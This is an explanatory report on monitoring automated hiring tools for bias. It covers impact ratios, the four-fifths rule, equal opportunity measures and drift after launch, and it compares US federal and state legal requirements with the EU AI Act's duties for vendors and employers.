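# Monitoring automated hiring tools for bias: legal requirements, tools and evidence

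## What does it mean to monitor a hiring tool for bias?

An automated hiring tool is software that scores, ranks, filters or recommends job applicants, whether or not a person makes the final choice. Monitoring such a tool for bias means tracking, for as long as an employer uses it, how applicants of different sexes, ethnic groups or ages fare at each step the software affects, and investigating when their results diverge. Counting the results is simple, but it is harder to decide which results to count and to work out what a gap between groups means.

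*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, reports that a typical job posting draws more than 100 candidates. That volume is much of the reason employers buy automated hiring tools. The survey also cites one count that found vendors offering more than 250 AI products for human resources work.

The vendor builds and sells the tool, and the employer uses it to hire (the European Union's AI Act calls them the "provider" and the "deployer"). Each has only part of the evidence. The vendor knows how the model works and may see results from many customers. The employer knows the job, chooses the settings and learns whom it eventually hired.

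### What the software does at each stage

Researchers divide hiring into slightly different stages, and *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) notes that the boundaries between them are not always rigid. Six are enough here: advertising, search, screening, ranking, interview and offer.

In advertising, language models draft the job ad and services such as Textio suggest more neutral wording, as *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024) describes. Ad delivery systems then determine who sees it. In search, platforms match profiles to a vacancy and give the recruiter a list, or recommend vacancies to job seekers. Bias at this point is hard for the employer to see, because people who never saw the ad didn't apply, so they are missing from its figures. As an example of such bias, Fabris and colleagues cite a professional network whose software recommended women as connections less often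 than men with similar success rates.

Screening is the stage where software most clearly rejects applicants. Résumé screeners extract an applicant's skills and experience and compare them with the job's requirements. Chatbots ask basic questions, and questionnaires filter applicants by criteria such as whether they have a driver's licence. Some vendors have candidates play short games, and a model uses the results to estimate their competencies or how closely they resemble the employer's current staff.

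Ranking software puts applicants in order for a recruiter to read and formally rejects nobody. For *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023), researchers shadowed human resources officers who were working through several candidate pools in the same week, with similar deadlines. The paper treats it as a realistic risk that a candidate's position on the screen will affect the outcome. An applicant in 400th place may go unread, which amounts to a rejection that no system records. Anyone monitoring a ranking tool therefore has to decide what counts as "passing", such as a place in the top 50 or a recruiter opening the file.

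At the interview stage, candidates record answers to set questions, and models infer personality or "hireability" from facial expressions, sentence length and tone of voice. At the offer stage, software estimates how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary and benefits. Fabris and colleagues point out that these estimates can reinforce existing wage gaps, because groups that have had less success negotiating pay may look willing to accept less.

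Most of the concern about bias is about the early stages of hiring. If few people from a group pass the initial screen, a fair interview process helps almost nobody in that group. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022), an article on hiring algorithms and US discrimination law, uses the term "empty theater" for such late efforts at fairness.

### Intent and effect

Discrimination law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact. Intentional discrimination is treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. An example is an employer setting its software to reject everyone over 55. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever anyone intended. For example, a rule that applicants must live within five miles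 of the office could exclude an ethnic group in a segregated city. EU law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination.

Outcome counts cannot distinguish disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, which need not be. A low pass rate for older applicants looks the same whether a manager wanted it or nobody noticed it. Monitoring still matters most for disparate impact, because when the rule is neutral there is no incriminating instruction to find, and the pattern of results may be the only sign.

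### Selection rate, impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a résumé screener passes 60 of the men and 22 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass the stage, so the men's rate is 30% and the women's is 22%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which for the women is 22 divided by 30, or 0.73.

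The usual test for that number is the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which were still in the 2024 edition of the regulations of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces federal job discrimination law (EEOC, 2024). The screener's ratio of 0.73 is below the threshold, and selecting two more women would have raised it to exactly 0.80.

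The ratio alone does not show whether the gap is due to chance, which requires a significance test, or whether it is unlawful. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. Even when adverse impact is firmly established, the procedure does not count as discriminatory under the guidelines if the employer has validated it, roughly by producing evidence that it measures something the job requires. The ratio also does not show how high the pass rates are. A screen that passed 3% of men and 2.2% of women would have the same ratio of 0.73.

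Disparities can also compound across stages. If women pass both a screen and the interview that follows at 85% of the men's rate, each stage meets the four-fifths rule, but women get through the two stages combined at only 72% of the men's rate. A later stage can also offset a disparity from an earlier one. The guidelines start with the result of the total process, which they call the "bottom line". If that shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually won't expect the employer to examine the separate parts. To know what its software is doing, an employer still has to examine the software's stage separately.

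On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional, and in July the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to them from the rules for federal hiring. By October the White House was reviewing the EEOC's proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The impact ratio remains a convenient summary of a gap even if the 0.80 threshold is dropped.

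### Counting only the qualified

One objection to the impact ratio is that it doesn't account for whether applicants could do the job. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) distinguishes measures of outcome fairness, which compare results between groups, from measures of accuracy fairness, which compare how often the tool is right about each group. Equal opportunity, which requires qualified applicants in each group to pass at the same rate, is an accuracy measure.

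The two approaches can give different results for the same screen. Suppose that 100 of the 200 men and 40 of the 100 women were qualified, and that the tool passed 50 of the qualified men and 20 of the qualified women, along with a few unqualified people of each sex. The tool meets the standard of equal opportunity because it passed half of the qualified applicants of each sex, but its impact ratio is still 0.73.

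Many psychologists who design employment tests would find evidence about predictive bias more persuasive than the ratio of selection rates between groups. Predictive bias means that scores are systematically too high or too low for a group. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that the American Psychological Association's principles for personnel selection call for practitioners to look for this bias, and explicitly reject the view that fairness requires equal outcomes.

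An employer can't directly check whether the applicants a tool rejected were qualified, because it learns how well people perform only by hiring them. Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues (2021), in *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*, suggest comparing the tool's decisions with those of another model or process, such as manual screening. This makes it possible to calculate pass rates for qualified applicants, but with manual screening the result depends on the recruiters' judgement of who is qualified. If the tool passed 50% of the men and 20 of the 40 women whom recruiters considered qualified, the comparison would show no gap. But if the recruiters had overlooked ten other qualified women, all of whom the tool also rejected, the tool would be passing only 40% of qualified women (20 out of 50), compared with 50% of qualified men.

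Later job ratings don't solve the problem. They exist only for people who were hired, and Fabris and colleagues cite evidence that stereotypes about competence can bias supervisors' ratings against women and Black employees. Equal opportunity is arguably the better idea of fairness, but the impact ratio is the measure an employer can calculate from records it already has, provided it knows which group each applicant belongs to.

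### How a tool comes to favour a group

Many screening models learn from earlier applications which features went with success. If managers mostly hired men, the model learns to prefer whatever those men had in common. The standard example is Amazon's experimental résumé tool, which the company never put on the market. *Fairness, AI & recruitment* (Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga, 2024) traces the tool's preference for men in technical roles to historical imbalances in Amazon's own hiring. Sparse data can also mislead. Kazim and colleagues warn that a model with high overall accuracy may make many errors on a minority group that its developers never examined separately.

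**Stand-ins for protected attributes.** Deleting sex and ethnicity from an application does not remove all information about them, because other details can correlate with them. Amazon's tool, for example, marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". Names and spoken languages can correlate with a migrant background, voice and appearance on video with gender, and education and housing with many other attributes. Distance from the workplace may help predict who will stay in a job, but Fabris and colleagues list it among the factors that can carry bias into hiring, because discrimination has shaped where people live.

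The same model can produce different results for two employers, because each chooses which questions disqualify an applicant, how much weight experience gets and where the cut-off falls. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women. With a cut-off of 60 points, 50 men and 45 women pass, so the impact ratio (the women's pass rate divided by the men's) is 0.90. Another employer, with more applicants than it can interview, uses the same model but sets the cut-off at 80 points. Only 20 men and 12 women pass, and the ratio falls to 0.60. A clean result from the vendor's own testing is therefore weak evidence about a customer that uses different settings.

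### Why results change after launch

A tool that treated groups alike in January may not do so in October. The applicants may change because the employer advertises on a new site or runs a recruiting drive. If the drive brings in many more women, some with less experience than earlier applicants, the women's selection rate may fall even though the software is the same. The guidelines mention this as a case where a large gap may not mean adverse impact. The employer may also start using the tool for a different job, such as warehouse supervisor after trying it out on sales staff, or the vendor may update the model, perhaps without the employer noticing.

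The tool's own decisions can also shift the results. Fabris and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each stage of hiring generates data for the next round. The next screener is trained on how long employees stayed, but those employees all passed the earlier screener, and there is no record of how the people it rejected would have done.

### Testing, auditing and monitoring

People use words like "audit" and "testing" loosely. Kazim and colleagues, for instance, use "audit" for checks of the input data, the model and the development process, but another writer would call much of this testing. The activities differ in when they happen and what data they use.

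In testing before launch, the vendor, or a cautious employer, runs the tool on old or invented applications and compares the results by group. Faults are easiest to fix at this stage, while the design is still open, and no one has yet lost a job because of them. But the tester has to choose the applications and settings by guessing who will apply and how employers will use the tool.

A bias audit compares a hiring tool's results across groups, using either records of real applicants from a fixed past period or test data. When the audit uses real records, its finding describes that period and can be out of date the next day.

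Continuous monitoring repeats the measurement while the tool is in use, with rules for when to investigate. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) argue that researchers have traditionally treated fairness as a static property, evaluated once on a fixed dataset, although real systems make decisions in sequence and in changing conditions. In their framework, a monitor reads outcomes as they arrive and gives a range within which the fairness measure probably lies. The monitor only observes, and they call a mechanism that changes outcomes an "enforcer".

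An annual audit can miss a problem that starts partway through the year, which ongoing monitoring could catch. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply every month, and the tool passes 30% of each through September. The vendor updates the model at the start of October, and the women's pass rate falls to 18% while the men's stays at 30%. An auditor who adds up the whole year finds that 720 of 2,400 men and 324 of 1,200 women passed. That gives an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold, even though the ratio for the last three months was 0.60.

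A monitor that covered October alone would have shown the 0.60 at the end of that month. One that tracked the average since January would have shown 0.96 and raised no alarm, because a long-run average moves slowly. Cano and colleagues note that after *t* outcomes, the latest one can have shifted the average by at most 1/*t*. Short periods, however, give small samples. October's figure rests on 18 women, few enough that chance could account for part of the drop, and an employer that investigated every bad month would spend much of its time investigating random variation.

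## What must employers and vendors check under United States law?

No federal statute requires an employer to monitor a hiring tool for bias. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, makes employers with 15 or more staff liable for unjustified disparities by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The main federal instructions for measuring disparities are in the Uniform Guidelines, which the Trump administration is trying to withdraw. Some states have their own rules, but most of those do not require anyone to measure outcomes either.

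### Records under the Uniform Guidelines

Under the Department of Labor's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), each employer "should maintain and have available for inspection" records that show how its selection procedures affect applicants of each sex and each main racial and ethnic group. An employer with very many applicants may keep these records for a suitable sample of applicants.

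An employer with 100 or more employees should check at least once a year whether the whole selection process for each job has an adverse impact on any group that makes up at least 2% of the relevant labour force. If it does, the employer should keep records showing which steps cause it, and keep doing so for at least two years after the adverse impact disappears. Smaller employers can keep simpler totals of applicants and hires by group.

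This yearly calculation is the closest federal law comes to a general duty to monitor, but it is a weak check because a yearly total can hide a problem that began late in the year. The guidelines also don't apply to an employer's duties under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act or to the disability provisions of the Rehabilitation Act (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000). An employer could therefore follow them exactly without learning how its screener treats applicants over 40.

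A separate EEOC regulation requires employers to keep applications and other hiring records for one year, or until the case ends if someone files a charge. These records can be used for a count, but the regulation doesn't require employers to make one.

An employer that finds adverse impact should change the procedure, drop it or validate it. The guidelines recognise three kinds of validation. Criterion-related validity means scores predict job performance, which an employer can check, for example, by comparing a résumé screener's scores with the later job ratings of the people hired. Content validity means the test samples the work, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct validity means the test measures a trait the job depends on.

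Validating a selection procedure requires extensive documentation. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the June 9 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity.

The employer is responsible for all of this. An employer may rely on a vendor's validation study if the jobs are similar enough, but under the guidelines, the vendor's general reputation and promotional material do not count as evidence that the tool works.

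### Are the guidelines still in force?

The guidelines appear to be in effect as of early December 2026. The Justice Department's lawyers called them unconstitutional but also described them as "still in effect today". The lawyers' opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't repeal a regulation.

The EEOC has split the repeal into two rules, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The first would rescind the interpretive part, which defines adverse impact and explains validation. The agency planned to issue a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but it seems not to have issued one since Law360 reported a White House review in October. The second would end the record-keeping requirements. In July it was still at the proposal stage, so the public must have a chance to comment before the rule is final.

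Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found no stated reason for the split. The likely explanation is the limit on the agency's powers. The EEOC (2026) notes in its regulatory plan that Title VII lets it issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Its account of what counts as discrimination was always an interpretation, which it can withdraw through a simpler process. Seyfarth advises that the existing duties remain until a final rule takes effect.

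A separate EEOC proposal would abolish the annual EEO-1 report, in which larger employers count their employees by job category, sex, race and national origin. The commission voted for that proposal on July 21, and the EEOC (2026) took comments until August 24. The employers' association DirectEmployers (2026) points out that this proposal does not change the guidelines' separate record-keeping requirements. The EEO-1 report would be little help in monitoring a hiring tool, since it counts employees and not the applicants the tool rejected.

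Larger federal contractors used to face a stronger requirement. Executive Order 11246 required them to analyse their applicant flow and hires for disparities and to keep an internal audit system, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### The 2025 executive order and the EEOC's response

On April 23, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law (Executive Order 14281). The order's stated aim is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

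The EEOC had already taken down its 2023 guidance on adverse impact in hiring software. In September 2025 it gave staff until the end of the month to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. The EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), signed on June 4, formalized this shift. According to CUPA-HR, an association of university personnel staff, the plan prioritizes intentional discrimination and describes it as "inherently more egregious" than unintentional disparities. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reads the plan as nearly eliminating disparate-impact enforcement. In late October, *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026), from SHRM, the professional body for human resources staff, reported that the agency had dropped its advice on screening out applicants with criminal records, which application software commonly does with a knock-out question.

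For most employers, the practical change is smaller than this suggests, because the EEOC never sued many of them. The law firm Littler (2026) counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on the substance of discrimination claims in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, nationwide and across all types of discrimination. The number was close to the previous year's and part of a general decline. A large employer was always more likely to face a claim from rejected applicants than from the agency.

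### Why private suits remain

The Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991, so neither a president nor the EEOC can remove them. An applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but can still sue if the agency closes the charge.

A disparate impact claim has three steps. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

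The Office of Legal Counsel reads each step in the employer's favour. It would presume that selection procedures are job-related and reject only irrational or arbitrary ones. It would require proof, from the first pleading, that the practice itself caused the gap, and would leave debatable questions about an alternative's cost or effectiveness to the employer's judgement. On this reading, an employer could probably defend a sensible-looking résumé screener without a validation study.

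Courts don't have to accept this, and the three arguments aren't equally strong. The requirement to identify a specific practice is settled law, and it is much of the reason outcome records for each stage are valuable in a dispute. The low bar for business necessity is more doubtful. The opinion relies heavily on a 2015 Supreme Court decision about housing, but Congress stated in the 1991 act that it meant to restore the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and other early employment cases. Crowell & Moring expect employers to use the department's arguments in court, but note that the opinion lacks the force of law.

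The opinion does not address age claims, which are central to *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading case against a hiring software vendor.

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under President Biden, defends the older view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, and that disparate-impact law sets the right test for any screen, which is whether it measures what the job requires. That is a good argument for keeping disparate-impact claims available, but it doesn't address the Justice Department's main objection, which is about what employers do to avoid being sued.

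The objection draws on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination. Before taking such a step, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance.

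None of this forbids measurement. The opinion expressly allows statistics as one kind of evidence of intent, and the Court in *Ricci* accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. An employer that finds a gap can fairly safely look for a faulty or irrelevant criterion, but it takes a legal risk if it raises a group's scores until the ratio reaches 0.80. The 1991 act separately bans adjusting the scores of employment tests by race or sex.

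If the guidelines are rescinded, employers will have less help in judging whether they comply with the law. According to the National Law Review's analysis, they would lose the accepted method of proving business necessity but still face liability, and it is an open question whether courts would keep using the guidelines' validation principles. Employers who throw away their records in anticipation could therefore lose evidence they need to defend themselves.

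### California, Illinois and New Jersey

**California** has the most detailed state rules in force on testing and records. The state's Civil Rights Council issued them under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, and they took effect on October 1, 2025. They apply to employers with five or more employees and cover automated systems that make an employment decision or help a person make one, including résumé screeners, assessment games, video analysis and targeted job ads. A vendor that screens applicants for an employer can count as that employer's agent.

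California's employment regulations require employers to keep hiring records for four years, twice as long as before. These records now include "automated-decision system data", which covers the tool's inputs and outputs and the data used to develop or customise it. Employers must also record applicants' race, sex and national origin, separately from the application. With both sets of records, an employer or investigator could calculate each group's selection rate years later.

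The rules make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim or defence, but they don't require it. A court or agency can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. A vendor's three-year-old test on a different type of job would presumably count for little. A test that found a large gap could do the employer more harm than good if the employer didn't act on it. This gives employers an incentive to monitor properly.

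California's Civil Rights Department investigates complaints and can sue, and applicants can bring their own cases. The state's employment regulations have long adopted the federal Uniform Guidelines by reference, so if federal agencies rescinded the guidelines, that wouldn't automatically end their use in California.

**Illinois** amended its Human Rights Act with House Bill 3773, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The amendment applies to any employer with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year. An employer violates the act if its use of artificial intelligence in recruitment, hiring or promotion has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. The amendment also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for protected attributes and requires employers to give notice that they use AI for these decisions. It does not prescribe a test or set a retention period for the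 tool's data. The Illinois Department of Human Rights takes complaints, which can go on to the state's Human Rights Commission or a court.

An older and much narrower Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, does require employers to collect demographic data. The requirement applies to employers that rely solely on AI analysis of recorded interviews to decide who gets an in-person interview. They must collect the race and ethnicity of applicants who do and don't get one, and of those they hire. They must report the figures every year to the Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity, which must analyse them for racial bias. Employers can avoid the requirement by having a person share in the decision, and it doesn't cover sex or age.

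**New Jersey's** Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025 under the state's Law Against Discrimination, which covers employers of any size. The rules apply to hiring in general and specifically address automated tools. If an applicant shows a disparate impact, the employer must show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest. This standard is far stricter than the rational purpose that would satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel. Even then, the applicant can point to a less discriminatory alternative. The rules set no schedule for testing and no special retention period for a tool's data, so employers' incentive to monitor is the risk of losing a case. The division enforces the rules, and applicants can also sue in state court.

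### Colorado's abandoned duty to monitor

Colorado came closest to imposing a general duty to monitor. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, with reservations, in May 2024. It would have required vendors and employers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, including hiring.

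For an employer, that meant running a risk management programme and completing an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment had to describe the known risks of discrimination, the metrics used to evaluate the system and the plans for monitoring it after launch. At least once a year the employer also had to review each system for discrimination. If it found any, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general. The act exempted many employers with fewer than 50 employees from the programme and the assessments, provided they didn't train the system on their own data.

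The act never took effect. It was due to start in February 2026, but after months of industry opposition legislators postponed it to the end of June. Senate Bill 26-189 replaced it on May 14, 2026.

The new law applies from January 1, 2027. Employers must tell applicants about their use of automated decision technology and offer human review of adverse decisions. Both vendors and employers must keep records for three years. The attorney general enforces the law, which drops the earlier requirements for a risk management programme and impact assessments.

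The two laws protect applicants in different ways. Human review may help applicants who request it after the tool misjudges them, but each review covers only one case. If a tool passes 30% of men and 18% of women, each rejection may look reasonable on its own, and the disparity appears only when someone compares the pass rates. The three years of records may make that comparison possible, but the new law does not require employers to make it.

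According to Littler, Colorado will also require workforce reports starting July 1, 2027, in the EEO-1 format as it stood in March 2026, even if the federal government abolishes its own report. Like the federal form, the state reports won't show whom a screener rejected.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI or automated decisions, including laws like these. The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

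The White House then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous, and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order also called for officials to propose to Congress a national law that would override conflicting state laws. It criticised Colorado's 2024 act in particular, saying that the act's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results. The April 2025 order had asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules.

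Overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so an executive order can't do it. A broad ruling would be difficult because Title VII expressly preserves state discrimination law, except where a state requires or permits something that Title VII forbids. A challenger could argue that this exception applies because a state rule pushes employers to adjust results by race. The argument would be weaker against rules like California's, which let an employer respond to a bad test result by fixing the tool.

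In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that states and cities were still adding requirements while the federal government withdrew its own. It advised employers that operate in several states to follow the strictest requirements. The table shows that few of these requirements involve measuring outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit, is the main exception among local laws.

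| Law | Explicit duty to monitor | Duty to keep records | Incentive to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | None | One year for hiring records, under an EEOC regulation | Liability for unjustified disparate impact |
| Uniform Guidelines (rescission pending) | Yearly adverse-impact check for each job, for employers with 100 or more staff; guidance, not statute | Results by sex, race and ethnic group; records for each step if there is adverse impact | Validation supports a defence |
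| California, 2025 rules | None | Four years, including the tool's data | Testing, or its absence, is relevant evidence |
| Illinois, House Bill 3773 | None | No period set for the tool's data | Liability for discriminatory effects |
| Illinois, Video Interview Act | Yearly race and ethnicity figures, only where AI alone decides who advances | Collection and reporting of those figures | State analysis of the figures for racial bias |
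| New Jersey, 2025 rules | None | No special period for the tool's data | Liability for disparate impact |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 (from January 2027) | None | Three years | Little in the act itself; general discrimination law still applies |

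## What does European Union law require?

The European Union's AI Act will require vendors to keep monitoring a hiring tool after they sell it, which most of the US laws above don't require. This duty was due to start in August 2026 for hiring tools, but lawmakers postponed it to December 2, 2027. Employers will also have to monitor the tool, although the act doesn't expressly require them to compare results between groups.

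Under existing EU discrimination law, an employer is liable for indirect discrimination if its résumé screener puts women or an ethnic minority at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify the practice. Like Title VII in the United States, these rules make employers liable for unjustified disparities but do not require anyone to measure them.

### Why hiring tools count as high-risk

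The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these by use and includes systems for recruitment and selection, in particular those that place targeted job ads, filter applications or evaluate candidates. According to the act's preamble, such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and perpetuate historical discrimination, for example against women, certain age groups and disabled people.

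An exception covers listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision (quoted in Skadden's *AI Act Update*, 2026). Software that only converts résumés to a common format might qualify. A tool that scores applicants almost certainly doesn't, because the exception never covers profiling, which includes automated predictions of how well someone will perform at work. A vendor that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

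A hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes that decision. This is how *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) summarises the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines, published on May 19, explain how the Commission interprets the high-risk list. The law firm Faegre Drinker's analysis, *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, describes a functional test of whether the AI meaningfully shapes access to jobs. Ranking software would probably meet that test even though it doesn't formally reject anyone. The firm adds that the rules may directly cover a US or UK company that uses a tool to assess candidates in the EU.

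### The new dates and the exemption for older tools

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act and has been in force since July 27, 2026. It delayed the duties in Articles 9, 10, 12 and 26 until December 2, 2027. According to its preamble, the delay was due to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up their supervisory authorities in time.

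It seems that no hiring tool can fall under Article 72, on post-market monitoring, before December 2027 either. Lawmakers did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 72, but they did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system.

Many tools may stay outside the rules for longer. If a vendor lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the start date, the act applies only once the system's design changes significantly. According to the amending regulation's preamble, this exemption applies to the "type and model" rather than to each copy. A vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to new customers in 2029 without the high-risk duties, and those customers would have no duties under Article 26. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

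The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining a screener on new applications counts as a significant design change. If retraining doesn't count, a vendor could update an exempt model every few months and keep the exemption, though each update could change the results for different groups. Counting it would give vendors a reason not to retrain old models, even when retraining would make them fairer.

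### What vendors must do

**Risk management (Article 9).** Vendors must identify the risks a tool poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. They must then reduce those risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, a résumé screener might mark down applicants with gaps in employment, which would hurt mothers returning to work. The vendor might remove employment gaps from the model's inputs, test the tool again and warn employers about any remaining effect. Vendors must continue this process throughout the tool's life and take account of what they learn from post-market monitoring.

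**Bias in the data (Article 10).** Vendors must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people employers will use the tool on. Article 10 emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. An example would be a screener trained on employees selected by an earlier screener.

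A vendor may be unable to examine the data behind another company's model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist, using as their test case a recruitment system that relies on an outside supplier's language model to read résumés, score applicants and produce a shortlist. The vendor of such a system is responsible for its compliance, but the researchers warn that the vendor may struggle to get the technical information needed to demonstrate compliance, both before launch and during use. The 2026 amendments should help somewhat, because a company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system must now agree in writing with the vendor on what information and technical access it will provide. Authorities can fine companies that don't.

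**Logging (Article 12).** A high-risk tool must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These logs must help identify risks and support monitoring by the vendor and the employer. Article 12 doesn't list the events that a hiring tool should record. A log of scores, times and software versions might be enough to comply, and it would show when an update took effect. But it wouldn't reveal a disparity unless someone could match the scores to the applicants' sex or ethnicity.

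**Post-market monitoring (Article 72).** Vendors must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the act's requirements. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. Vendors must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the tool's technical documentation.

Article 72 doesn't mention selection rates, but the stronger reading is that vendors need to look at results by group. Their monitoring has to show that the system still complies with the act's other requirements, including risk management, and discrimination is one of the main risks of a hiring tool. A vendor that never looked at results by group would find it hard to show that it was still controlling that risk. A vendor could argue that it need only track whether the scores predict what they are supposed to predict, because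 the act defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. Even under the stronger reading, the vendor decides what to measure.

### What employers must do

Under Article 26, employers must use a high-risk tool according to the vendor's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. They must also monitor its operation "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the vendor of what they find. Employers who control the tool's input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

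If the employer has reason to think using the tool as instructed may put fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the vendor and the national authority that supervises the market, and suspend use of the tool. A breach of fundamental rights law counts as a "serious incident", which the employer must report immediately. Authorities can fine a large company that breaches Article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

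These rules give employers a reason not to test their tools for bias. An employer that calculates an impact ratio of 0.60 may have to report the problem and stop using the tool during a recruitment drive, while one that never calculates the ratio can more easily claim that it had no reason for concern. California's rules handle this better because they make the absence of testing relevant evidence against an employer.

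Employers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The same minimum applies to logs that vendors control, which matters when the tool runs on the vendor's servers. Six months is short for studying hiring, and less than the four years California requires. A company that recruits graduates every autumn, for example, could delete one year's logs before the next intake and be unable to compare the two.

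Public employers and private organisations that provide public services must also assess a high-risk tool's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it (Article 27). Most private employers don't have to do this for a hiring tool.

### No set metric, frequency or threshold

The act doesn't prescribe a measure of fairness for hiring tools. Article 9 requires vendors to test against metrics and thresholds that they choose in advance and that suit the tool's purpose. One vendor could choose the impact ratio and another equal opportunity. The same results can fail the first measure and pass the second, as in the earlier example of a screen with a ratio of 0.73.

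The act also sets no interval for monitoring. Risk management requires "regular systematic review", which could mean monthly or yearly. EU law has no four-fifths rule either. The test in EU discrimination law is whether a practice puts a group at a "particular disadvantage", which the law doesn't define numerically.

The original act required the Commission to supply some of this detail in a binding template for monitoring plans, due by February 2026. The amended Article 72 requires only guidance, including a template that the preamble describes as voluntary, by September 2, 2027, three months before the duties begin. According to the preamble, dropping the binding template gives vendors more flexibility to design a system that suits their organisation, but it will make monitoring results harder to compare between vendors.

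### European standards on bias

Technical standards are the other likely source of detail. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that match the act's requirements. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities will presume that a vendor who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Vendors may comply in other ways, but many will probably adopt the standards because that is safer.

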